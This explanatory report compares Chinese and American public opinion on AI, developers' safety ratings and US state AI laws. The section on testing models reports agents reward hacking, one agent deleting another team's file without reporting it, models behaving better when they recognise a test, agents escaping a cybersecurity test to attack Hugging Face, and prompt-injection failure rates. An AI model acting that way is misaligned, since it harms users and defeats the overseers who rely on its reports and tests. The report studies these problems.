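Preference falsification, in which respondents misreport their real views, is a more serious worry in China than in most countries pollsters study. The students in Corvino and Li's survey answered anonymously, but they had to supply a WeChat ID to be paid. Face-to-face interviews might make people even more guarded, particularly when the interviewer works for a state institute.

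Political scientists can estimate how much people conceal by using a list experiment. Suppose researchers want to know how many people fear that AI will escape human control. They divide 2,000 people at random into two groups of 1,000. The first group sees three harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle," and each person reports only how many of them are true. The second group sees the same three statements plus "I fear that AI will escape human control," and again each person reports only a number. Because chance decided who went into which group, the two groups should agree with the harmless statements equally often, and any difference in the averages comes from the extra one. With invented averages of 1.95 and 1.60:

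share who hold the fear ≈ 1.95 − 1.60 = 0.35, or 35%

Nobody can tell which individuals those are. If only 20% of a third group admit to the fear when asked directly, about 15% of people are concealing it.

This privacy makes the estimate less precise. If individual counts have a standard deviation of 0.9, the 35% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, so a study of this size would miss a small amount of concealment. The method also fails to protect anyone who agrees with all four statements, since an answer of "four" reveals their opinion. Researchers therefore choose the harmless statements so that few people would agree with all of them.

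Such experiments have found a great deal of concealment about politics in China. Robinson and Tannenberg (2019), in *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states*, found that direct questions overstated support for the regime by about 25 percentage points. In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024), Carter, Carter and Schick found that support for the Communist Party was above 90% when people were asked directly, but only 50% to 70% in list experiments. Both studies were about the regime, not AI, and all of the AI surveys described above relied on direct questions.

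The gap is probably smaller for AI, because it is less dangerous to give an opinion about chatbots than about the party. Worrying about losing control of AI is not disloyal, since Xi Jinping has himself warned that China must not let the technology "spiral out of control," as The New York Times reports. The students also chose surveillance or loss of privacy as the most concerning AI risk more often than any other, which is an awkward answer in a country whose police use facial recognition widely. Years earlier, 76.3% of the 8,000 people surveyed by the state broadcaster and Tencent saw some forms of AI as a threat to their privacy, according to *The increasing use of artificial intelligence is stoking privacy concerns in China* (Soo, 2018).

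In the KPMG survey, 69% of Chinese respondents and 35% of Americans said that AI's benefits outweigh its risks. If we make the harsh assumption that fear led people to conceal their views and inflated the Chinese figure by 25 points, as much as it inflated stated support for the regime, the true figure would be 44%. The gap between the countries would shrink from 34 points to 9, but the Chinese would still be more optimistic.

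### Control and consent

List experiments can't correct for censorship, because people may sincerely report opinions they formed from filtered news. The New York Times reports that crashes involving self-driving cars drew wide attention online before censors removed posts about them, and that state media compared concern about taxi drivers' jobs to the Luddite movement. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2019 study by Cui and Wu in which Chinese people who used more media saw more benefits in AI but not more risks. Brauner and colleagues suggest government control of the media may be the reason.

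The public does hear about the dangers that authorities choose to publicize. In May 2023, police publicized the case of a Fuzhou businessman who lost 4.3 million yuan in ten minutes to AI-assisted fraud. Two months later, about half of respondents to the academy's survey had followed news of such scams, more than had followed any other recent AI story on its list.

In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026), the human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang argues that the lack of public resistance to AI in China comes from "control, not consent." Censors have removed articles that asked whether China was becoming an "AI island" cut off from foreign tools, or that warned about the quality of AI-made creative work. Authorities deleted the law professor Lao Dongyan's posts and suspended her account after she criticized a proposed national cyber identification system and warned about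 big data surveillance. Wang adds that the government has dismantled the kinds of independent groups, such as labor organizations and digital rights campaigners, that turn private worries into public pressure in other countries.

Wang's evidence is better for explaining why there is no organized movement than for judging private opinion, because there would be equally little protest whether people were content or resentful. Her main examples also concern surveillance and national strategy, which are more sensitive than the safety of AI models, and she accepts that people can complain about job losses and scams.

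The official press covers job losses in some detail. *人工智能对就业的新一轮冲击调查* (2026), an investigation by the provincial newspaper Zhejiang Daily (浙江日报), describes a quality supervisor in Hangzhou whose company cut his pay and then dismissed him because AI could do his work. A court awarded him more than 260,000 yuan. But the article also presents the disruption as temporary growing pains and resistance to AI as a mistake.

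### The last bus

Zilan Qian, writing in the magazine Asterisk in May 2026, thinks that much of what looks like enthusiasm for AI in China is fear of being left behind. She traces the fear to the late 1990s, when China restructured its state enterprises and more than 24 million workers lost state-sector jobs by the end of 1999. The economy of the northeast, the old industrial heartland, collapsed while the Pearl River Delta in the south grew rich. Fortunes diverged so fast that people blamed those who fell behind for lacking skill or effort, and officials described the changes as inevitable.

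The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the resulting attitude a "last bus" mentality, the belief that anyone who misses the current opportunity will not get another. In Qian's account, the last bus was learning English around 2000 and learning to code in the late 2010s. In 2023, more than 250,000 people paid for rudimentary AI courses. In 2026, thousands lined up outside technology companies to have engineers install OpenClaw, an AI agent, on their phones, although the state had warned about its security.

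Someone with this attitude would tell a pollster that AI has more benefits than drawbacks, just as English was "beneficial" to people who never used it. Qian notes that 95% of respondents in one survey were willing to accept AI, while 49% believed it would replace jobs. She argues that most survey questions can't distinguish excitement about AI from a belief that nobody can risk missing it.

If Qian is right, people should fear their rivals more than AI itself. In the Tencent–Fudan survey, 62.0% feared that someone better at using AI would replace them, 7.7 points more than were uneasy about AI doing their core tasks. People who remember the layoffs should also be especially nervous. S&P Global found that 55% of Chinese respondents aged 55 and over feared for their jobs, compared with 35% of Americans of that age. The way people talk about AI can also fit Qian's argument. Wu Weibin, an actor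 who lost work to AI-generated dramas, told 浙江日报 that he was powerless to fight the technology and could only join in. He is now teaching himself to make AI films.

But each of these findings has a simpler explanation. Older workers may be nervous because retraining is harder for them, regardless of what they remember of the 1990s. If pollsters asked, American office workers might also say they fear a colleague who uses AI well more than a chatbot. Skilled users in the Tencent–Fudan survey were more anxious than beginners, but they were also far more confident that they could adapt (84.8 versus 64.5), which is hard to explain by fear alone.

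### The case that the optimism is real

Many Chinese people have good reason to expect new technology to improve their lives. The New York Times cites driverless taxis in more than a dozen cities, medical chatbots that spare patients long lines at hospitals, and leading AI models that are mostly free. The writer Afra Wang recalls that her grandmother once walked five hours to buy a clock so that her children wouldn't be late for school. Her grandmother now shops on her phone, and delivery drones fly above her apartment. To someone with that history, AI looks like further progress.

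Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) gives much the same explanation and adds stronger legal safeguards as another reason. As the state news agency, Xinhua has an interest in this explanation, which may still be correct.

Other countries are a better test than Chinese testimony of whether Chinese optimism about AI depends on the political system. Indonesians were about as excited as the Chinese in Ipsos's survey, and Nigerians were the most optimistic in Public First's, although neither country censors news about AI as China does. Corvino and Li likewise found that their students' optimism resembled opinion in developing countries. Growth, or the hope of it, can therefore make people very optimistic without a one-party state. Online samples are biased in all these countries, though, so the comparison may exaggerate optimism everywhere.

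People can also be optimistic about AI and still take its risks into account. Brauner and colleagues asked 60 people in China and 52 in Germany to rate possible effects of AI. Chinese participants were more positive, but perceived risk counted almost as much as perceived benefit in their overall judgments (coefficients of −0.463 and +0.484). German participants gave benefits about twice the weight of risks. Both groups were small convenience samples. Brauner and colleagues cite an earlier German–Chinese comparison that also found greater acceptance of AI in the Chinese sample but did not confirm a difference in fear.

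Many people's optimism is probably genuine, even if censorship and caution inflate the figures by an unknown amount. Qian accepts that some of the optimism is real, especially among those who prospered after the 1990s. Her argument and Yaqiu Wang's are stronger as explanations of how people act on the fear that exists alongside it. People respond to the threat by learning to use AI, and those who would rather oppose it have almost no way to organize.

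### Concern about frontier risks

Very little of this evidence concerns the dangers that frontier developers test for. The household survey's risk questions covered topics such as job loss, privacy and biased algorithms. Most of what is known about Chinese views on human extinction comes from the 1,028 students.

The students ranked misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. American adults also put AI last when Rethink Priorities asked them a nearly identical question, so the ranking is weaker evidence of complacency than it seems. When Corvino and Li asked the students to rank the risks of AI against each other, existential risk received the second-most first-place votes, after surveillance. The students seem to have thought extinction unlikely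 but worth worrying about. Most (60.7%) rejected the idea that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States.

Those answers date from April 2024, before AI agents were in wide use, and the mood on elite campuses may have changed since. In November 2026, an essay about AI by a humanities student at Tsinghua spread widely online. *《模型一代》一文爆火，为什么年轻人是受AI冲击影响最大的人群*, a post on the demography blog 严肃的人口学八卦 (2026), said the essay had touched on a general anxiety among young people. It also reported that, in the blog's own survey, the students who used AI most were the most worried that it would replace them. But students can worry about their careers without thinking that AI might escape human control.

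The data therefore support the claim that elite Chinese students in 2024 were less worried about extinction than American adults were. GlobeScan found that only 13% of young Chinese considered AI's dangers very serious in 2025, which suggests that the difference extends beyond two universities. Neither source shows how many older or rural people have heard that AI might escape human control, or whether those who fear it would want a company to delay a model. Researchers could ask both questions directly in the next household survey and also use a list experiment to ask the first to part of the sample.

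## Whether developers' safety conduct follows national opinion

American developers score higher than Chinese ones in most published safety ratings, which is what we would expect if public concern makes developers more careful. But the ratings depend largely on what companies publish, and the gap between the best and worst American developers' scores is larger than the gap between the American and Chinese averages.

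### What safety spending leaves visible

A developer's staff is one visible sign of its safety spending. Job titles are a poor guide, because a company can use the word "safety" for an engineer who stops a chatbot from insulting customers and for one who studies whether a model would resist shutdown. Outsiders can often tell only whether a team exists. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at Elon Musk's xAI. At Alibaba, it found that the Qwen model team and the company's security team shared safety work.

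The amount of computing power a developer gives to safety work is harder to observe. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI smarter than people. It dissolved the team within a year, and insiders told Fortune that the team never received that share. Without their accounts, outsiders could not have known whether OpenAI kept the promise.

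Published research is the easiest evidence of developers' safety work to count. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by subject. Interpretability, which tries to work out what is happening inside a model, was the second-largest subject at 24%, behind training with human feedback. Safety evaluations, which test whether a model has dangerous abilities, made up 11%. None of the papers covered how to limit the damage from a model that might be working against its developer.

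Companies may have studied the problem without publishing their work, either to avoid helping competitors or attackers or because writing a paper is a chore. The count also gives a weekend's experiment the same weight as a year's project. It includes no Chinese developer, so it can't be used to test whether companies do less safety research in countries where the public is less worried.

### Promises in Washington and Seoul

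In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed up in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, report publicly on safety and protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence that each of the 16 companies had met them. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

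The researchers counted only information that the companies themselves had released by the end of 2024, so a zero can mean either that a company broke its promise or that it kept it without saying so publicly. This matters most for the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero, because companies have good reason not to publish details of their defenses that could help thieves. Apple also had only five months between signing and the cutoff. The scores can't show whether the promises changed anything, since some companies were already testing their models before they signed.

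At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and several more joined later. The Chinese signatories were Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI. None of them had published a framework by November 2025, but several signatories from other countries hadn't either. By June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Z.ai still had no framework. The institute's reviewers also told the French developer Mistral, another signatory, to publish a full framework.

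Chinese developers have made different commitments, nearly all of which they could meet without publishing anything. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes commitments that 17 companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. The companies pledged to assess models before release, keep testing them afterward and fix vulnerabilities. An updated version, which five more companies signed in July 2025, also covers the misuse of AI "in frontier fields."

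Chinese law also requires developers of public chatbots to register their models and pass a security assessment before launch, so regulators see some safety work that the public doesn't. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but it hasn't published the results. An index of public documents would miss this work. The size of the gap is uncertain because Zhang and colleagues find that the Chinese rules mostly target content and security problems rather than catastrophes.

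Counting published frameworks reveals little about whether they will restrain developers. The Seoul signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. By June 2026, the Future of Life Institute found, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which all have frameworks, had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally near such limits, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's leaders can override its safety advisory group. xAI also has a framework, but no procedure there connects a crossed threshold to a decision about release.

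### Grading whole companies

Two indices are meant to cover more than a single set of promises. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models, from training data to effects on users. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition, which may partly reflect new indicators and the addition of companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The largest American developers scored in the middle, according to the researchers because they want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little reason to aim for a high one.

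The AI Safety Index is broader. Seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. The evidence runs through June 3, 2026. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators, and the Future of Life Institute averaged their grades, with an A worth 4.0 and an F worth 0. The table uses the scores the institute published in July 2026.

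| Developer | Home country | Score, July 2026 | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D− | D− |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | D | F |
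| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | D | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | not graded | F |

The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the experts disagreed. It also campaigns for stricter control of AI and designed the index to put reputational pressure on companies. A panel chosen by an industry group might have weighed the same evidence differently, though that is no reason to dismiss the grades. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in use.

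The American lead depends heavily on which area the experts graded. If we convert their letter grades to numbers, the five American companies average 2.20 for information sharing, and the three Chinese companies average 0.90. For current harms, meaning damage that AI already does, the averages are 1.48 and 1.37. Z.ai and Alibaba each received a C− for current harms, above Meta's D− and xAI's F. The overall gap between the countries therefore comes far more from information sharing, risk assessment and governance than from current harms.

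### Testing the models themselves

Independent testers can run a released model even if its developer publishes nothing. They often test for reward hacking, in which an AI agent exploits a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task properly. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives agents opportunities to skip a verification step, infer answers from nearby data or tamper with the functions that grade them.

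The security startup Gray Swan published the widest recent comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. Its researchers put 20 models through 25 scenarios and recorded how often each one cheated. They keep the test items private so that developers can't train on them. Faisal (2026) describes one scenario in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, in which the tester asked an agent to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

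| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Nvidia, Z.ai, Moonshot and others | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
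| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Small differences in the table may be due to chance. For example, the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its ranking relative to OpenAI's models could be wrong. But the gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 is too large to be due to chance.

Cheating rates also depend on the test. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that the evaluator METR found that Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on tasks from an early version of one benchmark. Testers can also miss cheating. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used another AI model to search records of what agents did, and it treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because that model may overlook some cases.

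A model may also behave better when it recognizes a test. OpenAI reports in its documentation, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing that it was being tested. Its test results therefore call for extra caution, even though it had the lowest cheating rate. In July 2026, agents running on earlier OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

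No single test measures safety in general. Google has the worst results on one test but some of the best on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the tracker, lists how often models gave way across 15 different attacks. The rates were lowest for Google's Gemini 4 Argon (2.3%) and Gemini 4 Carbon (2.5%), compared with 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and 94.3% for a model from Nvidia, an American company.

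These tests measure how a model behaves, not why its developer trained it that way. A company might train an agent not to fake its results simply to please paying customers. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to developers, although it says it pays for the public ones itself and keeps control of the results.

### Setting countries side by side

The simplest way to test whether conduct follows opinion is to compare each country's level of concern with its developers' safety scores. Americans were more worried than the French in Pew's 2025 survey (50% against 35%), and in most polls that include China, its public is among the least worried. On the AI Safety Index, American developers averaged 1.78 and Chinese developers 0.74, while Mistral, the only French company, scored 0.33.

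The United States and China fit the theory that public worry about AI makes companies more careful. France doesn't, because its public is probably more worried than China's, yet its developer, Mistral, ranked last. Mistral also operates under the European Union's AI law, which may be more effective than the company's low grade suggests, since one company is too small a sample to judge the law's effect across Europe.

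Even if the three countries had ranked in the same order on public concern and on developers' safety conduct, the match would be weak evidence that conduct follows opinion. Three countries can be ranked in six ways, so the two rankings would match by chance one time in six. Companies in the same country face the same level of national concern, so the nine companies provide only three observations for this comparison, and grading more American companies wouldn't add another.

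The result also depends on the survey question. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, support for regulating AI was slightly stronger in China than in the United States, even though Chinese developers have lower grades.

The comparison is also difficult because the United States and China differ in almost everything else that could affect a developer's safety conduct. Since January 2026 California has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, while China requires developers to satisfy regulators before launch. American companies therefore have a legal reason to produce the documents that raise their scores on safety indices. The index's reviewers also gave Chinese companies some credit for their government's rules, writing that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflect the regulatory environment "rather than independent safety leadership."

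The best Chinese models are also some months behind the best American ones, and a developer has less reason to test for dangerous abilities that its model is unlikely to have. Chinese developers release many of their models with open weights, so anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw it later. Any of these differences could produce the American lead even if Chinese and American opinion were identical.

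Nationality does go some way toward predicting a company's score. The squared distances of the nine scores from their overall average add up to 5.72, and differences between the three national averages account for 3.05 of that:

share of variation between countries ≈ 3.05 / 5.72 ≈ 0.53

About half the variation lies between countries and half within them. The national effect is weaker than that suggests, because sorting the nine companies at random into groups of five, three and one would put a quarter of the variation between groups on average. The remaining national effect includes the effects of law, money and technology as well as opinion.

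### Developers that face the same public

Comparing developers within one country removes most of these differences. Anthropic and xAI both face American public opinion, recruit from the same pool of engineers and operate under the same federal government, yet Anthropic scored 2.66 on the AI Safety Index and xAI scored 0.65. That 2.01-point gap is almost twice the gap between the American and Chinese averages.

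Other assessments show a similar range. Fourteen of the 16 companies in the White House study are American, and their scores run from 13% to 83%. IBM and xAI are 81 points apart on the Foundation Model Transparency Index. In Gray Swan's tests, Grok 4.7 cheated about 64 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra.

American and Chinese developers' safety results also overlap. In the December 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index, Z.ai ranked above Meta, although The Independent summarized the results as American companies doing best and Chinese companies worst. By July 2026, both Z.ai and Alibaba ranked above xAI. In Gray Swan's tests, the Chinese open-weight models did worse on cheating than the leading American models but better than Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

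All the American companies face the same level of public concern, so differences this large are more likely to come from leadership, commercial strategy and technical skill. Wang and colleagues found that the six companies that scored highest on the White House commitments were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that works on the safety of advanced models. Membership may have encouraged better conduct, or companies that already cared about safety may have been more likely to join.

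Cheating rates for Google's models ranged from 8.0% to 62.8% of runs, although the models all came from one company with the same leaders and legal duties. Neither American opinion nor Google's corporate values can easily explain so large a difference. A model's size, training and release date probably matter more. One model's cheating rate is therefore weak evidence of how careful its developer is in general.

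Scores have also changed when opinion hasn't. Between December 2025 and July 2026, OpenAI and xAI received lower grades and Meta a higher one, while the share of Americans mainly concerned about AI barely moved between Pew's 2025 and 2026 surveys. A different panel or a new indicator could account for a change of a third of a grade. xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh is harder to explain that way, and no shift in national opinion happened at the right time to explain it either.

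Companies' disclosures also seldom cover the AI issues that the public cares about most. For *The Public Wants to Believe in Corporate AI*, the polling and research group Just Capital asked 2,012 Americans in March 2026 to rank their priorities for AI. The top three were preventing harm, deception and manipulation; keeping humans in charge; and protecting personal data. The group then read what 110 companies disclose about AI. Only 16 mentioned preventing harm, deception and manipulation, 27 mentioned human oversight and 37 mentioned customer privacy. Most of the 110 do not build frontier models, but these counts are low even though the group picked 104 of the companies because they rank highly for responsible business.

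### What a shared public could still do

None of this rules out an effect of opinion on the whole American group. Suppose that each company's score is the sum of a national effect, N, which includes public opinion, and a company effect, C. The difference between two American companies is then:

(N + C₁) − (N + C₂) = C₁ − C₂

Comparing American developers with each other cancels out the national effect, whether it is large or zero. If public concern had lowered every American model's cheating rate by ten percentage points, Grok 4.7 would still be 50.1 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra. National opinion therefore can't explain why American developers differ, but the comparison leaves open how any of them would behave if Americans were unconcerned.

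The rankings give little support to the idea that the companies most exposed to the public respond to it most. Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses, leads the AI Safety Index, while Meta, with its huge consumer audience, trails far behind, and Apple came last on the White House commitments. But Anthropic's high score may reflect its founders' motives rather than who its customers are. A fairer test would compare how companies changed after concern jumped between 2022 and 2023, but none of the four scorings graded companies before the jump.

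Some forces act on all the leading American developers at once. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire outside safety auditors. If they comply, comparing careful companies with careless ones won't show the rule's effect, because all of them will have auditors.

Most of the group also moved together in weakening their pledges to pause, this time away from the strict safety standards that most Americans say they want. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the voluntary system began to erode before governments had built a durable replacement. Competition is the most likely cause, because some of the new pledges depend on what competitors do. Public concern may have kept the companies from retreating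 further, but it was not strong enough to stop them from weakening their most burdensome pledge.

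## Elections and the threat of law in the United States

Most Americans want stricter AI rules, but their opinion has no consequences for developers until officials act on it. Since 2024, a vetoed bill, two state laws, several lawsuits and a midterm election have tested whether officials will act and whether developers then become more careful.

### When American policy follows opinion

When American policy changes, it usually moves the way the public wants. In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, Page and Shapiro (1983) compared 357 shifts in Americans' policy preferences between 1935 and 1979 with what governments did afterward. Policy changed in 231 cases, and in 66% of those it moved in the same direction as opinion. In about a third of all cases it didn't change. Burstein (2003) reviewed later research in *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* and concluded that opinion has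 more influence on issues people consider important. When few voters are paying attention, officials can follow donors or their own views at little risk.

Policy also affects opinion. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, starts from the fact that few people know exactly how much regulation or defense spending they want, though most can say whether they want more or less. In his model:

R = P* − P

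P* is the amount of policy the public wants, P is the amount it has, and R is its demand for more, or P* − P. If the public wants AI rules of strictness 7 on a ten-point scale and has rules of strictness 3, its demand for more is 4. If people notice a new law that raises strictness to 5, that demand falls to 2 and the pressure on officials eases.

American demand for AI rules hasn't eased in this way. In the Annenberg surveys, the share saying the government had done too little held steady from early 2026 to that summer, even though California's new law had taken effect in January. Either people think the new rules are far too weak or, more likely, few have heard of them.

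Gilens and Page (2014) doubt that ordinary people's opinions have much effect on government policy. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, they compared answers to 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002 with what the government did within four years. Once they accounted for what affluent people and organized interest groups wanted, the estimated effect of average opinion was close to zero. Even changes that 80% of the public favored happened only about 43% of the time.

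Critics reply that the method can't easily separate the influence of groups that want the same things. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that the middle class and the rich agreed on about 90% of those proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. So average Americans often get what they want, though perhaps only because richer Americans want it too.

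The two groups may differ on AI safety. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs put less weight on safety than other people did. If Gilens and Page are right, legislators will tend to follow that group, and a poll showing 80% support for strict rules will overstate the chance that they become law.

### Acting before a law arrives

A developer may change its conduct to prevent a law from passing. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) set out the theory in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. Citizens have to spend time and money to organize for a law, so they will do it only if the law would bring a large enough improvement. A company that makes part of the improvement voluntarily leaves them with less to gain, and they may give up. In simplified form, a voluntary step pays off if

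c < (p₀ − p₁) × L

where c is the cost of the step, L is what the law would cost the company, and p₀ and p₁ are the chances of the law passing without the step and with it. To use invented figures, suppose a law would cost a developer $200 million and a published safety framework would reduce its chance of passing from 50% to 20%. The framework is then worth up to $60 million. If the law had only a 5% chance to begin with, and the framework reduced that to 2%, it would be worth at most $6 million.

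The theory implies that companies will do less than the law would have required, since otherwise they would have no reason to prevent the law. It also implies that they will do less when the threat recedes. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found some support for the theory in the chemical industry, where toxic emissions fell faster in states with more members of conservation groups. But companies can also join voluntary programs instead of improving. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied Responsible Care, a program chemical companies set up after the deadly gas leak in Bhopal, India. Its members reduced their pollution more slowly than companies outside it.

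The record of AI developers fits the theory loosely. They made their White House commitments in 2023, when Congress was holding hearings on AI and President Biden was preparing an executive order. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and by June 2026 the leading developers had weakened their pledges to pause. But competition would also explain why they weakened them, and the threat of state law was growing over the same period. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

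### California's vetoed bill

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost over $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to follow a written safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. The state attorney general could have sued developers whose violations caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

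Polls from the two sides gave very different results. A YouGov poll for the Economic Security Project, whose California affiliate co-sponsored the bill, found that 78% of registered voters nationwide supported it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in support and 46% against. Question wording probably explains much of the difference, because few voters would have known enough about the bill to have an opinion before the pollster described it. A legislator could reasonably conclude that voters liked the idea of AI safety rules and would not punish anyone over the details.

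OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz lobbied against California's SB 1047, and several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them and then wrote that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. Both houses passed it by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them, and said this could give the public a false sense of security. He had earlier warned that the bill could have a chilling effect on the industry.

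Newsom's veto was consistent with the Chamber's poll, while the legislature's vote had been in line with the national one. He could not run for governor again, so California's voters had little power to punish him. Few would probably have tried anyway, since few voters rank AI as their top issue.

### What the new state laws changed

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and Wiener based a narrower bill, SB 53, on their recommendations. It dropped the audits, the shutdown requirement and the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. Anthropic endorsed it, and other developers opposed it less strongly than they had opposed SB 1047. Newsom signed it exactly one year after the veto.

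SB 53's main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models above the same computing threshold. The leading American companies were already doing some of what it requires.

| Requirement in SB 53 | Practice before 2026 | What the law added |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had one | A duty to follow it and to justify major changes publicly within 30 days |
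| Publish a report on each new frontier model | Common, but sometimes late | A deadline no later than release |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Voluntary | A 15-day deadline, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Summarize catastrophic risks from models used inside the company | Occasional | Regular confidential summaries to the state |
| Protect employees who report dangers | Company policies | Legal protection |

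The deadline for model reports addressed an existing problem. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish its safety documentation until about three weeks later. Incident reports and internal risk summaries are a larger change, but developers send them to California's emergency services office, not the public. The office's first anonymized summary is due in 2027, so outsiders can't yet tell how much developers have reported.

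The duty to follow a published framework could matter most, because it lets the state fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own rules. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework called for. OpenAI denied it. Before 2026 the same complaint would have threatened only OpenAI's reputation. But because each company writes its own framework, the law also gives companies a reason to promise less. Five months after SB 53 took effect, the Future of Life Institute found that xAI's framework doesn't connect crossing a threshold to a decision about release.

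New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. Supporters cited a poll in which 84% of New Yorkers backed the bill, and the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after legislators agreed to bring it close to SB 53. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fine for repeat violations from $30 million to $3 million. The law still goes further than California's by requiring developers to report incidents within 72 hours and creating a state office to oversee them. It doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027, so any influence on disclosure so far comes from companies preparing for it.

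Public opinion can't explain why Newsom vetoed one bill and signed the next, since polls showed strong support for AI safety rules in both years. The content of the bills and the strength of industry opposition had changed. In both states, popular support helped produce a law, while negotiation with the industry removed the provisions that could have stopped a model's release. The laws mostly require disclosures, many of which the leading developers were already making.

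### Who paid for the midterms

AI companies and investors financed both sides of the 2026 midterm fight over AI, mainly through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network's biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

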